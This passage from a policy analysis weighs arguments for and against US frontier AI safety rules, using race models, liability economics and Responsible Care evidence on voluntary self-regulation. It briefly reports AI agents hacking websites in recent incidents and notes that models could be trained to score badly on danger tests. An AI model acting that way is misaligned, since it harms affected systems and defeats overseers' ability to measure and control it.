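Suppose instead that each setback does harm worth h to people outside the race, in the same units as the table. Society is then better off with two safe teams if 1 > s(1 − p) − ph, or

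p > (s − 1)/(s + h).

If the harm is ten times what a team earns in a safe race, the lower threshold drops from 33 per cent to about 4 per cent. The upper threshold stays at 78 per cent because the teams don't pay for the harm, so rules help over a much wider range. If liability law made each team pay in full for the harm it caused, the upper threshold would fall to 14 per cent, but a company may not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe.

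Faster AI can also benefit outsiders, which would raise the lower threshold again. Defenders of restraint presumably don't think developers face a one-in-three chance of losing everything. If the real risk is nearer 10 per cent, leaving both teams alone is better in the original model, but a rule is better in the version with large harm to outsiders. Much of the disagreement should therefore be about how large that harm is compared with the public's gain from speed.

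More competitors make the problem worse. With five teams, the lower threshold stays at 33 per cent, but the upper one rises from 78 to 94 per cent, because a single unsafe team is enough to win the race. Several American companies compete at the frontier, which means much of the pressure on safety could exist without China.

Real people don't follow the thresholds closely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants play a similar game in which unsafe work was one and a half times as fast as safe work and the maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no significant difference, and participants often chose unsafe work even at 90.

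The state of the race seemed to affect participants' choices. They were more likely to choose unsafe work after their opponent had done so, and falling behind also made them less careful. The researchers found this in exploratory analyses after their planned tests had failed, and governments have advisers and more time to think than participants in an experiment. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it suggests that telling leaders they are losing a race could make them take more risks.

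### A lead can pay for safety

In Han and colleagues' model, the teams start out even, unlike the United States and China. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, gives teams different levels of capability. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is its probability of avoiding disaster.

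The teams also have a level of enmity, e. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the runner-up would have to take so much extra risk to overtake the leader that it isn't worth trying. With a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 if e is 1 and 0.8 if e is 0.5.

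In this model, "leading by a lot" is a reason to be more careful. On September 29, President Trump drew nearly the opposite conclusion when explaining why he hadn't wanted to do more with China: "Because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" A large lead makes an agreement less urgent, but it also makes it easier to prioritize safety at home. The rivalry argument is stronger when the lead is small, although a country in a close race is also most tempted to build something unsafe.

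Armstrong and colleagues found, surprisingly, that giving competing teams more information can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, their formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both capabilities are public. If enmity is 0.5, the last two figures fall to 19 and 23 per cent. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and all capabilities public, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent.

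In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that races are safer when rivals can see each other's capabilities, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. They allowed for luck instead of assuming that the team with the best score always wins. Rivals with this information may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners.

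They illustrated this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviets had 4 intercontinental missiles to its 40, but by 1965 it had more than 1,000. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 illustrates the other danger. It publicly showed how close the two space programmes were and made the Americans speed up theirs. The researchers picked these cases to fit the model, so the cases don't test it.

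The missile race is still a good reason to measure China's progress carefully before citing it as an argument against a rule. The findings on information also matter for a rule's design, because publishing exactly what each model can do might make rivals less careful if the race is close and small leads are decisive. A developer could instead report those details to the government in confidence and publish only its safety procedures.

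A big lead isn't always safe either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* found that a lagging country doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap raises the risk when the rivals are very hostile. So American leaders who want to use their lead for safety also have a reason to keep relations with China from getting worse.

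### Rules for one company, one country or both

The rivalry argument is strongest against a restriction that binds a single company. If Anthropic has to slow down and OpenAI doesn't, Anthropic may fall behind while the frontier will advance almost as fast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that voluntary action by one company would not be enough. The rivalry argument therefore counts against Sacks's advice to slow down alone, and against the government's June 2026 export order, which restricted only Anthropic.

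If a federal rule binds every frontier developer in the United States, no American company loses ground to another by obeying it. Chinese developers would still be free to race ahead, so the objection keeps some force, and it gets stronger the more the rule slows development. Incident reports and audits slow it very little, a long review before release slows it more, and a limit on training slows it a great deal.

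A domestic rule also removes only part of the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues considered races in which the loser's risky tests can also cause a disaster. Both sides then invest less in safety, because each gets only part of the protection its investment provides. American rules can't prevent an accident in a Chinese laboratory, but they can prevent one at home that would harm Americans whichever country was ahead.

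Under some conditions, the leader even gains by slowing down alone. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh modelled two companies whose capabilities can advance faster than a slowly rising safety threshold. Once the more capable company passes that threshold, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low enough, both race. If it is high enough, racing by both is no longer stable, but it is stable for the company that is behind to race while the leader goes a certain distance past the threshold and then pauses until its rival or safety research catches up. At risk levels in between, either pattern can last, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

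Fudenberg and Koh modelled companies but think their results might apply to the United States and China. If so, the leader gains from restraint whenever the danger is great enough. But the model assumes that both sides know the danger and would suffer equally from a disaster. If China thought the risk was much lower than the United States did, it might use an American pause to take the lead and keep going.

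The objection that China won't restrain itself applies to an agreement between the two countries only if China would refuse to agree or would break its word. Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, has called for "mutual slowing", and Amodei wants negotiations with China. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September doesn't commit either of them to slow down.

Another paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), explains why such an agreement would depend on monitoring. In its model, two companies develop a technology that becomes more dangerous as it advances, and each can stop for good at any time. Each prefers to continue as long as the proportional gain in profit from further progress exceeds the added rate of disaster. If each learns immediately when the other stops, both will have stopped by the time the risk exceeds the gain. If they learn too slowly, stopping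 alone achieves little, and both may continue until disaster occurs.

If each company believes the other is likely enough never to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Better monitoring can backfire when the companies trust each other moderately, because each may wait to see the other stop first. Monitoring has to be fast enough that a company gains almost nothing by waiting.

AI would be difficult to monitor because developers can keep their best models private. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that the longer capabilities stay hidden, the bigger the lead a cheat can build before anyone responds. Counting chips could help, since inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than a piece of software. But a chip count wouldn't show what a developer had trained, so inspectors would also need some access to the companies' records.

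The more relevant objection to an agreement is President Trump's remark that a country in the lead has no reason to do anything. This is a sound reason to wait if the lead will last and the danger is small. But if China is catching up, America will have less to offer each year in exchange for Chinese restraint, so it has a reason to negotiate while it is still ahead.

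## What other arguments are made for restraint, and what are the replies?

Opponents of new American rules also make arguments that don't depend on competition with China. They say that existing law is enough, that rules protect big companies from competition, that regulators know too little, that state laws conflict, and that officials would abuse any new power. Only the first, if correct, would make every new guardrail unnecessary, while the others mostly count against rules of a particular design.

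### Existing law is enough

In September 2026 President Trump wrote that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to", according to The Indian Express's *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that this was not the time for new laws, and that Congress might consider them once product liability and consumer protection law had proved insufficient, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. Ferguson also rejects talk of AI agents "breaking loose". He said audit trails showed that the agents in recent incidents had been following instructions, and suggested that the developers who instruct them should be liable, according to The Straits Times's *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*.

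The FTC is investigating whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies broke the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. An investigation like this can change companies' behaviour without a new rule. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to start keeping detailed logs of who authorised an AI agent's task and what limits applied, because they may have to show the logs to the FTC.

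The Justice Department has been slower to turn its attention to developers. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, its first AI task force existed only to challenge state laws, and a new one took over that group's staff and open cases in October. The new task force mainly coordinates cases against people who misuse AI, but one of its leaders said the department would also press companies to maintain safeguards over how their systems behave. National Law Review reported that the new task force will write guidance on judging companies' compliance measures and advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation".

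Private citizens and states can sue too. One tracker counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, according to *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, an article by the free-speech group FIRE. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

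Whether these laws cover the harm is still uncertain. OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, arguing that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). FIRE describes an older case in which a court refused to hold a publisher liable for a mushroom guide, although two readers who trusted it needed liver transplants. An agent that breaks into a computer does more than give information, so that precedent may not protect its developer. But the main federal hacking statute covers people who "intentionally access" a computer, and the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that such laws fit autonomous agents badly. Several senators from both parties want new civil and criminal liability for AI makers (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

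Even where the law clearly applies, it mostly takes effect after the harm has occurred. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. The threat of lawsuits can deter companies in advance, but only up to the amount they could lose. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the company's expected loss is at most $50 million, because it can't pay more than it has. A precaution that removes the risk for $100 million a year would therefore be worthwhile for the public but not for shareholders. A legal duty to test could make the company take the precaution anyway.

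The effect of existing law also depends on who enforces it. In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson opposed the FTC's order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, and the agency cancelled the order after he became chair. His predecessor, Lina Khan, agrees that existing laws already apply to AI, but she wants regulators to use them against the biggest companies (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers (2026), in *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*). People who agree that no new statute is needed can therefore still want very different amounts of regulation.

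The argument for relying on liability law is fairly good for harms such as fraud, where the victim can sue and the company can pay. It is much weaker for catastrophes. A court ruling that a developer must pay for a break-in by its AI agent would strengthen the argument, but some harms would still be too large for any company to cover.

### Rules protect the companies that are already big

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation usually works this way, and that established companies often use it to keep out competitors.

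In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He repeated the charge in September 2026, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown and an exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate it. FTC chair Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were "asking for barriers to entry" (Godoy, 2026, in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

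The worry that rules burden small developers more than large ones makes economic sense, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A yearly bill of $5 million, which the biggest developers would hardly notice, would take a quarter of the income of a start-up with $20 million in annual revenue.

The usual answer is to exempt small developers, as California and Illinois do with computing and revenue thresholds. Broadband Breakfast reported that the FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models above the same computing threshold. The start-up in the example would probably pay nothing, while Anthropic, which Sacks accused of wanting the rules, would have to comply.

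A company that crosses the computing threshold isn't a typical start-up. Reaching the threshold takes about 28 million chip-hours on chips that perform 10^15 operations a second, which would cost $56 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Reporting duties would add little to that cost.

Thresholds do give a developer just below the $500 million revenue line a reason to postpone its next big contract, since earning a little more would bring new duties. Legislators could reduce this distortion by phasing the duties in. But the distortion favours small companies, whereas Sacks fears that rules will favour large ones.

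The capture argument is much stronger against licences and antitrust exemptions. A licensing board could keep a new company waiting for years, and companies that agree to slow down together may be hard to tell apart from a cartel. Some antitrust experts say existing law already lets competitors coordinate to prevent catastrophes, and OpenAI's top lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. These are good reasons to refuse a broad exemption, but they have little to do with incident reports.

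Incumbents can still write the standards when there are no binding rules. According to Baker Botts, the large companies that signed the White House accord agreed to set safety standards themselves. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's plan, arguing that a few commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules, and his objection also applies to the accord.

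Opponents of regulation also disagree about whom it would hurt. The Straits Times reported President Trump as saying that the regulation AI executives were requesting would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" if government applied it strongly. Sacks, however, thinks they want rules because rules would help them. Each could be right about some rule, but they can't both be right about the same one. A company's motives are a poor guide to whom a rule would hurt, and it is better to check who would pay and who could still enter the market.

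### Regulators know too little, and rules age quickly

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about new technologies. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is expensive. Opponents of early AI rules emphasise how little is known about the harm, while supporters emphasise how expensive it would be to make changes later.

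Some of the knowledge needed to oversee AI is indeed lacking. Keith reported that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said in December 2026 that legislators must first define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards. Alan Butler, head of the civil-liberties group EPIC, wants more regulation than Schruers does, but he also questioned whether existing agencies have the expertise to oversee AI.

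How much officials' limited technical knowledge matters depends on what a rule requires them to know. Suppose a legislature wants to stop models from helping people make biological weapons. If it bans models that score above 60 per cent on some test, it must know that the test measures the danger and that 60 is the right limit. A year later, developers may have trained their models to do badly on that test, or the test may miss a new danger. If the legislature instead requires developers to publish how they test for the danger, what they found and what went wrong after release, the companies supply most of the technical knowledge. They can also improve their tests without waiting for an amendment.

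Utah state representative Doug Fiefia has proposed duties of this kind. His bill would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, and would protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew it in 2026 and plans to bring it back.

Such duties require less foresight, but still some. Legislators have to decide what counts as an incident, and a disclosure rule can be too easy to satisfy. If a developer promises to ask its model ten easy questions about pathogens, and does so, an auditor who checks only whether it kept its promise will have to pass it. Someone outside the company must be able to recognise a weak test. Schruers's suggestion of using bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization might help, but industry experts do much of the work there, which raises the worry about capture again.

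Broad rules stay useful longer than precise ones. Congress banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in 1938, and the FTC is now applying those words to companies whose agents hack websites. But companies can't easily tell in advance what a broad rule requires, and officials have more discretion. A numerical threshold is clearer and leaves officials less discretion, but it goes out of date sooner.

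The argument that too little is known about AI to write good rules is weaker when it comes from people who want to rely on lawsuits, because judges and juries would still have to decide whether a developer's precautions were reasonable. Judges and juries would at least know what went wrong, but for dangers nobody has yet seen, that knowledge would come too late to prevent the first harm.

The lack of knowledge is thus a strong reason to avoid detailed technical limits and a weak reason to avoid disclosure.

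### State laws make a costly patchwork

State legislators introduced 1,134 bills to regulate AI in 2025 and enacted 131 of them, according to CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). A company that operates nationwide may have to follow many of these laws, and some could conflict. Schruers cited online safety laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal data they can use to do so.

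CCIA, which according to CFO Dive lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, estimated that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off from 2026 to 2035. Of this, $39 billion would come from cheaper contractors and $561 billion from extra tax revenue.

In its estimate for contractors, CCIA assumed that the government would spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade, that AI makes its users 15 per cent more productive, and that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20 per cent. Multiplying 15 per cent by 20 per cent gives a saving of 3 per cent, or $39 billion. But that figure is right only if an extra 20 out of every 100 workers start using AI. If 30 out of 100 already use it and adoption rises by a fifth, only 6 more start, and the saving is 0.9 per cent, or about $12 billion.

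The tax estimate has a bigger problem, because CCIA attributed all of AI's projected economic gain to preemption, as if AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained. CCIA took the gain from Arnon (2025), *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a Penn Wharton study that projected AI would raise GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035. CCIA calculated that this would be worth about $660 billion in that year, and assumed that 17.3 per cent of each year's extra output would go to the Treasury. But Arnon compared an economy with AI to one without it, and state laws don't appear in the formula.

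If uniform rules instead raised AI's contribution by 20 per cent, the figure CCIA used for contractors, the extra tax revenue would be about $94 billion. Arnon's very preliminary estimate is that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, less than CCIA expects from preemption alone. CCIA's estimate has also changed a lot. Its *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), by the same economist six months earlier, put the savings at up to $269 billion using other forecasts.

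Compliance may still be costly even if the estimate is bad. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, reported that 65 per cent of small businesses were concerned about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. However, that figure measures concern rather than actual costs, and most of these businesses use AI but don't train frontier models.

Only three states have passed safety duties for frontier developers, and their laws are similar, so the patchwork of state laws these companies face is still small. Where the laws differ, a company can often comply with all of them by following the strictest. For example, a developer that meets Illinois's usual reporting deadline will also meet California's longer one, provided it reports everything that either state counts as an incident. Contradictory laws, where obeying one means breaking another, are a much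 more serious problem, so counting contradictions would be more informative than counting bills.

Many supporters of preemption want federal rules. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked Congress to displace certain state laws temporarily while it develops a national framework. Schruers said that preemption "for its own sake" wasn't the objective. Butler would have Congress match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law. That would protect people in states without AI laws, and companies would face fewer differences between states' rules if few states went further.

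The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* objected that the alternative to state laws is almost no lasting federal AI law, rather than one coherent statute. That was still true in December 2026. Fiefia opposed even a three-year block on state laws, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

Congress has sometimes blocked state rules without writing equivalent federal ones. In 1978 it barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services while phasing out federal control of fares, but it kept federal safety regulation of aircraft. The equivalent for AI would be to preempt state safety laws only once a federal safety law exists. The patchwork argument supports having one set of rules, which could be strict.

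### Officials could abuse the power

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries about what the government can already do to AI companies. Cato wrote that officials gave little or no justification when they used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, has since said that the administration would probably impose such controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate".

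Cato calls this jawboning, meaning that officials use the threat of punishment to get an agreement that is voluntary only in name. No published criteria define when a company has failed to cooperate. Cato fears that a president could declare a model dangerous when the real complaint is that its answers are "too woke" or spread misinformation. The fear has some basis. Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* reported that the FTC proposed in July to treat secret ideological shaping of a chatbot's answers as a possible deception of consumers. FTC chair Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force.

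Cato goes slightly too far when it says that a company has no recourse in court. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties to punish or suppress views the government dislikes. But a company would have to prove that motive, which is hard when officials don't publish their reasons. Export controls are especially hard to challenge because in 2018 Congress exempted export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's usual rules on judicial review.

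Fear of official abuse is not in itself a reason to oppose every AI statute, because officials imposed the June controls without one. The Straits Times noted that the government had to use export law because there was no AI-specific safety law. If Congress does nothing, officials keep that power, and companies still have to guess what will lead officials to use it.

A statute wouldn't necessarily be better. If Congress created a licence for frontier models and left the export powers alone, officials would have two ways to punish a company instead of one. A licence also gives officials a lot of leverage, because a company can't release a model until they approve it. Incident reporting gives them less, because a company doesn't need permission to file a report, although officials could still investigate their critics' reports more aggressively than their friends'.

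Cato's concern is therefore a reason to prefer a clear statute to no statute, provided that it limits the government too. The statute could specify which capabilities justify blocking a model, require written reasons within a few days, make a blocking order expire unless officials renew it, and let the company appeal to a judge who can see classified evidence. It would also have to stop officials from using export law to avoid those limits. Congress could pass such limits without giving developers any new duties, so Cato's concern isn't by itself a reason for guardrails on companies. But Cato doesn't oppose guardrails on companies, and it calls guardrails against the risks of frontier AI important.

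The fear of abuse is also hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law is enough. The broad powers that let officials deal with a new danger without asking Congress are the same ones Cato wants Congress to define. Someone who trusts the current administration with these powers may not trust the next one, which could use them against different companies.

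## Why would a developer's safety practice depend on the rules it expects?

Some safety spending may make sense to a developer only as a way to avoid regulation or prepare for it, so federal restraint could put that spending at risk. Developers might still stay reasonably careful without a new federal rule, as most arguments for restraint assume, because they have their own reasons to avoid disasters.

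### How restraint could change what developers do

The regulatory threat is how likely companies think it is that binding rules will follow if they don't restrain themselves. A developer that fears a strict testing law may test voluntarily to make legislators less likely to pass one. If it thinks the law is coming anyway, it may still start early, because building a testing team is easier over two years than in two months. A government that credibly promises not to add rules weakens both reasons.

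Leaving the rules unchanged also means that less careful developers can undercut careful ones, as the race models describe. And without a duty to report, a developer that quietly drops a test may face no consequences, because outsiders may never find out.

Developers have other reasons to be careful, even without a new rule. Victims can sue. A bank that wants a model for customer service may ask for test results before signing a contract, because it doesn't want the model to leak account details. An insurer can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it. Researchers who think their employer is reckless can leave for a rival, which hurts the employer when few people can do the work. A serious accident can also ruin a company's reputation.

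Declining to add rules could even improve safety, because detailed rules go out of date quickly. A developer that didn't have to keep running outdated tests could move the staff who run them to better ones. But it could also move them to building the next product, so this argument works only if the other pressures to invest in safety are strong.

### The price of heading off a rule

A simple model shows when the threat of a rule is enough. A voluntary measure costs a company V, a binding rule would cost it M, and q is the chance of the rule if the company does nothing. If the measure is certain to head off the rule, the company adopts it when

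V ≤ qM.

Suppose V is $30 million and M is $100 million. At q = 0.5, doing nothing has an expected cost of $50 million, so the company spends the $30 million. At q = 0.1, the expected cost is only $10 million, so the company does nothing. The company's choice changes at q = 0.3. If the threat falls from 0.5 to 0.35, the company keeps the measure, but if it falls further to 0.25, the company drops it.

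Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modeled a polluter and a regulator negotiating over how much pollution to cut. They found that with one company, there is always some agreement that benefits both sides, partly because a voluntary agreement lets the company choose cheaper methods. The agreed cut generally grows with the probability of legislation. If that probability is high enough, the cut may reach the level that is best for society, but it may also fall short.

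The basic condition leaves out a company's other reasons to be careful, and it assumes that the measure removes the threat completely. Let B be what the company gains from the measure anyway, for example through fewer lawsuits, and let the measure lower the chance of a rule from q₀ to q₁. The company then adopts it when

V − B ≤ (q₀ − q₁)M.

If B is 25, the measure has a net cost of 5, and the company will pay that to remove even a 10 per cent chance of the rule. If B is zero and the measure lowers the chance only from 50 to 30 per cent, the company would spend 30 to save 20, so it won't adopt the measure.

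A rule can therefore be likely without giving companies much reason to restrain themselves. If legislators will pass it whatever companies do, companies have a reason to prepare for it, but they can't prevent it by behaving well. Nor do they need to behave well to avoid rules that a president will refuse anyway. The incentive for restraint is strongest when a government will act only if companies misbehave. A mild threat of this kind is FTC chair Andrew Ferguson's view that Congress might consider new laws once existing ones had proved insufficient.

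The threat can also come from several governments. A developer might see a 10 per cent chance of a federal rule and, independently, a 40 per cent chance of an equally costly state rule. The chance of at least one is then 46 per cent, above the 30 per cent at which the voluntary measure in the first example becomes worthwhile. If the president rules out the federal rule, the chance is still 40 per cent and the developer keeps the measure, but if Congress blocks the states instead, the chance falls to 10 per cent and the developer drops it. Preemption without federal duties could thus weaken safety practice much more than federal restraint alone.

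### Several companies, one threat

Segerson and Miceli found that an agreement is less likely when several companies are involved, because each may leave the effort to the others. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an industry-wide rule that would cost each of five developers 100. Each developer can spend 30 on safety, which lowers that chance by 10 percentage points. If all five do, each spends 30 to avoid an expected cost of 50. But any one of them can drop out, save 30 and add only 10 to its own expected cost.

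This doesn't always ruin the effort. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that must meet a joint target to avoid an emissions tax, and found that some companies would still take part while others did nothing. The example of the five developers shows why. If legislators will be satisfied once three developers adopt the measure, and two already have, the third pays 30 to avoid 50, and the remaining two pay nothing.

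According to *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets*, if everyone shares the benefits of lower emissions whether or not they helped, a stable agreement forms only if the regulator sets a target for the industry. A government that wants companies to regulate themselves should therefore tell them how much they need to do.

### When voluntary measures prevent a better law

People who want a law have to spend time and money campaigning for it. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue that companies can discourage such a campaign by restraining themselves just enough that a law no longer seems worth the effort.

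For example, suppose a law would be worth 50 to the public, but passing it would take a campaign costing 20. If companies offer a voluntary measure worth 31, the law would add only 19, so nobody campaigns. The measure is weaker than the law, but the public ends up with 31 instead of the 30 it would have had after paying for the campaign.

That good result requires the public to judge the measure correctly. If the measure seems worth 31 but is worth only 10, people give up a law that would have left them 20 better off. This mistake is easy to make with AI, because few people outside a developer can tell a demanding safety test from an undemanding one. The people at risk may also not be the ones who decide whether to campaign.

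*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest environmental programmes by companies made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. If people react the same way to AI, the White House accord could reduce support for binding audits before anyone knows whether the companies have kept their promises.

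Some evidence also suggests that companies respond to the threat of regulation itself. Maxwell and colleagues measured that threat by growth in conservation group membership, and found that companies reduced their toxic releases when it rose. The measure isn't ideal, since conservationists can also embarrass a polluter or organise a boycott without a legislature's help.

### What happened in the chemical industry

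Nash found that trade associations had imposed environmental codes in industries that the public and government considered unsafe or untrustworthy. American chemical companies were in that position in the 1980s, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 their trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and no outsider had to check the results.

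King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used federally required emissions reports to follow 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the programme. After it began, members improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company or facility only with itself over time, but that comparison is a weak test because it relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The safest reading is that they found no sign that the programme sped up its members' improvement, even though the whole industry's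 toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half.

If companies joined because they expected trouble cutting pollution, comparing them with non-members would make the programme look worse than it was. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this using data on each company's other plants. For example, if local pressure in New Jersey leads a company to join, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member for reasons unrelated to that plant's own pollution. They also found no reduction in pollution across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to plant size, was 7 to 9 per cent higher than that of similar non-members.

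The same programme seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3 per cent. But this figure depends heavily on the statistical correction. Slides by the same researchers, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. The researchers attribute this to the kinds of companies that joined, and estimate that members would have had 4.31 without the programme. Their result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and a simpler method that matched similar plants gave a reduction of 0.66. The programme probably reduced accidents, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

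Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's explanation for the difference fits the model well. Preventing accidents saves a company money on insurance and lawsuits, and much of the work is getting managers to pay attention. Responsible Care made chief executives sign the safety reports and face pressure from their peers at regular meetings. Reducing pollution often requires expensive equipment, and the law left several of the pollutants unregulated, so the company gained little from reducing them. In the model's terms, B was large for accidents and small for pollution.

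Outside checks don't automatically improve such a programme. Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory in 2005, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Serious accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit, but supporters of AI audits shouldn't assume hiring an auditor is enough.

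King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful. A federal regulator backed the institute. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

### Promising and following through

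A company under threat can spend less by only appearing to do the safety work. In the first example, suppose a safety policy that nobody follows costs 5 instead of 30 and satisfies legislators unless someone exposes it. If the chance of exposure is d, and exposure brings the original threat back, the empty policy has an expected cost of 5 + dqM. At q = 0.5, the company does the real work only if d is above 50 per cent. At q = 0.1, the empty policy's expected cost is at most 15, so the company wouldn't do the real work even if exposure were certain. The threat and the scrutiny must both be fairly strong for the company to do the real work.

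Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) studied when American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves. Using data from 1993 to 2003, it found that facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and much less likely if they had poor compliance records. Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found that self-policing facilities had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, but only if their records were already clean.

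Short and Toffel also found that facilities followed through more often when they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions, which is awkward for the threat model. The two results can both be right, because a threat may lead more facilities to promise, but those that promise under pressure may be less sincere than volunteers and do only the minimum. The setting also differs, since Short and Toffel studied sanctions under an existing law, whereas the model is about the chance of a new one. They concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

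Regulators don't have to do all the monitoring. In *Virtue or Else*, Short told Ruvinsky that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs". For AI, independent researchers and journalists might do the same if they have access to the models and records they need.

### How far AI resembles these industries

Frontier AI has far fewer companies than the chemical industry. Each company is therefore easier to watch and less able to rely on the others to keep a joint promise, since one refusal can make the promise fail. The nuclear industry also had few companies, but King and Lenox noted that regulation limited economic competition among them. Frontier developers compete hard, so they have more reason than nuclear companies did to leave precautions to their rivals.

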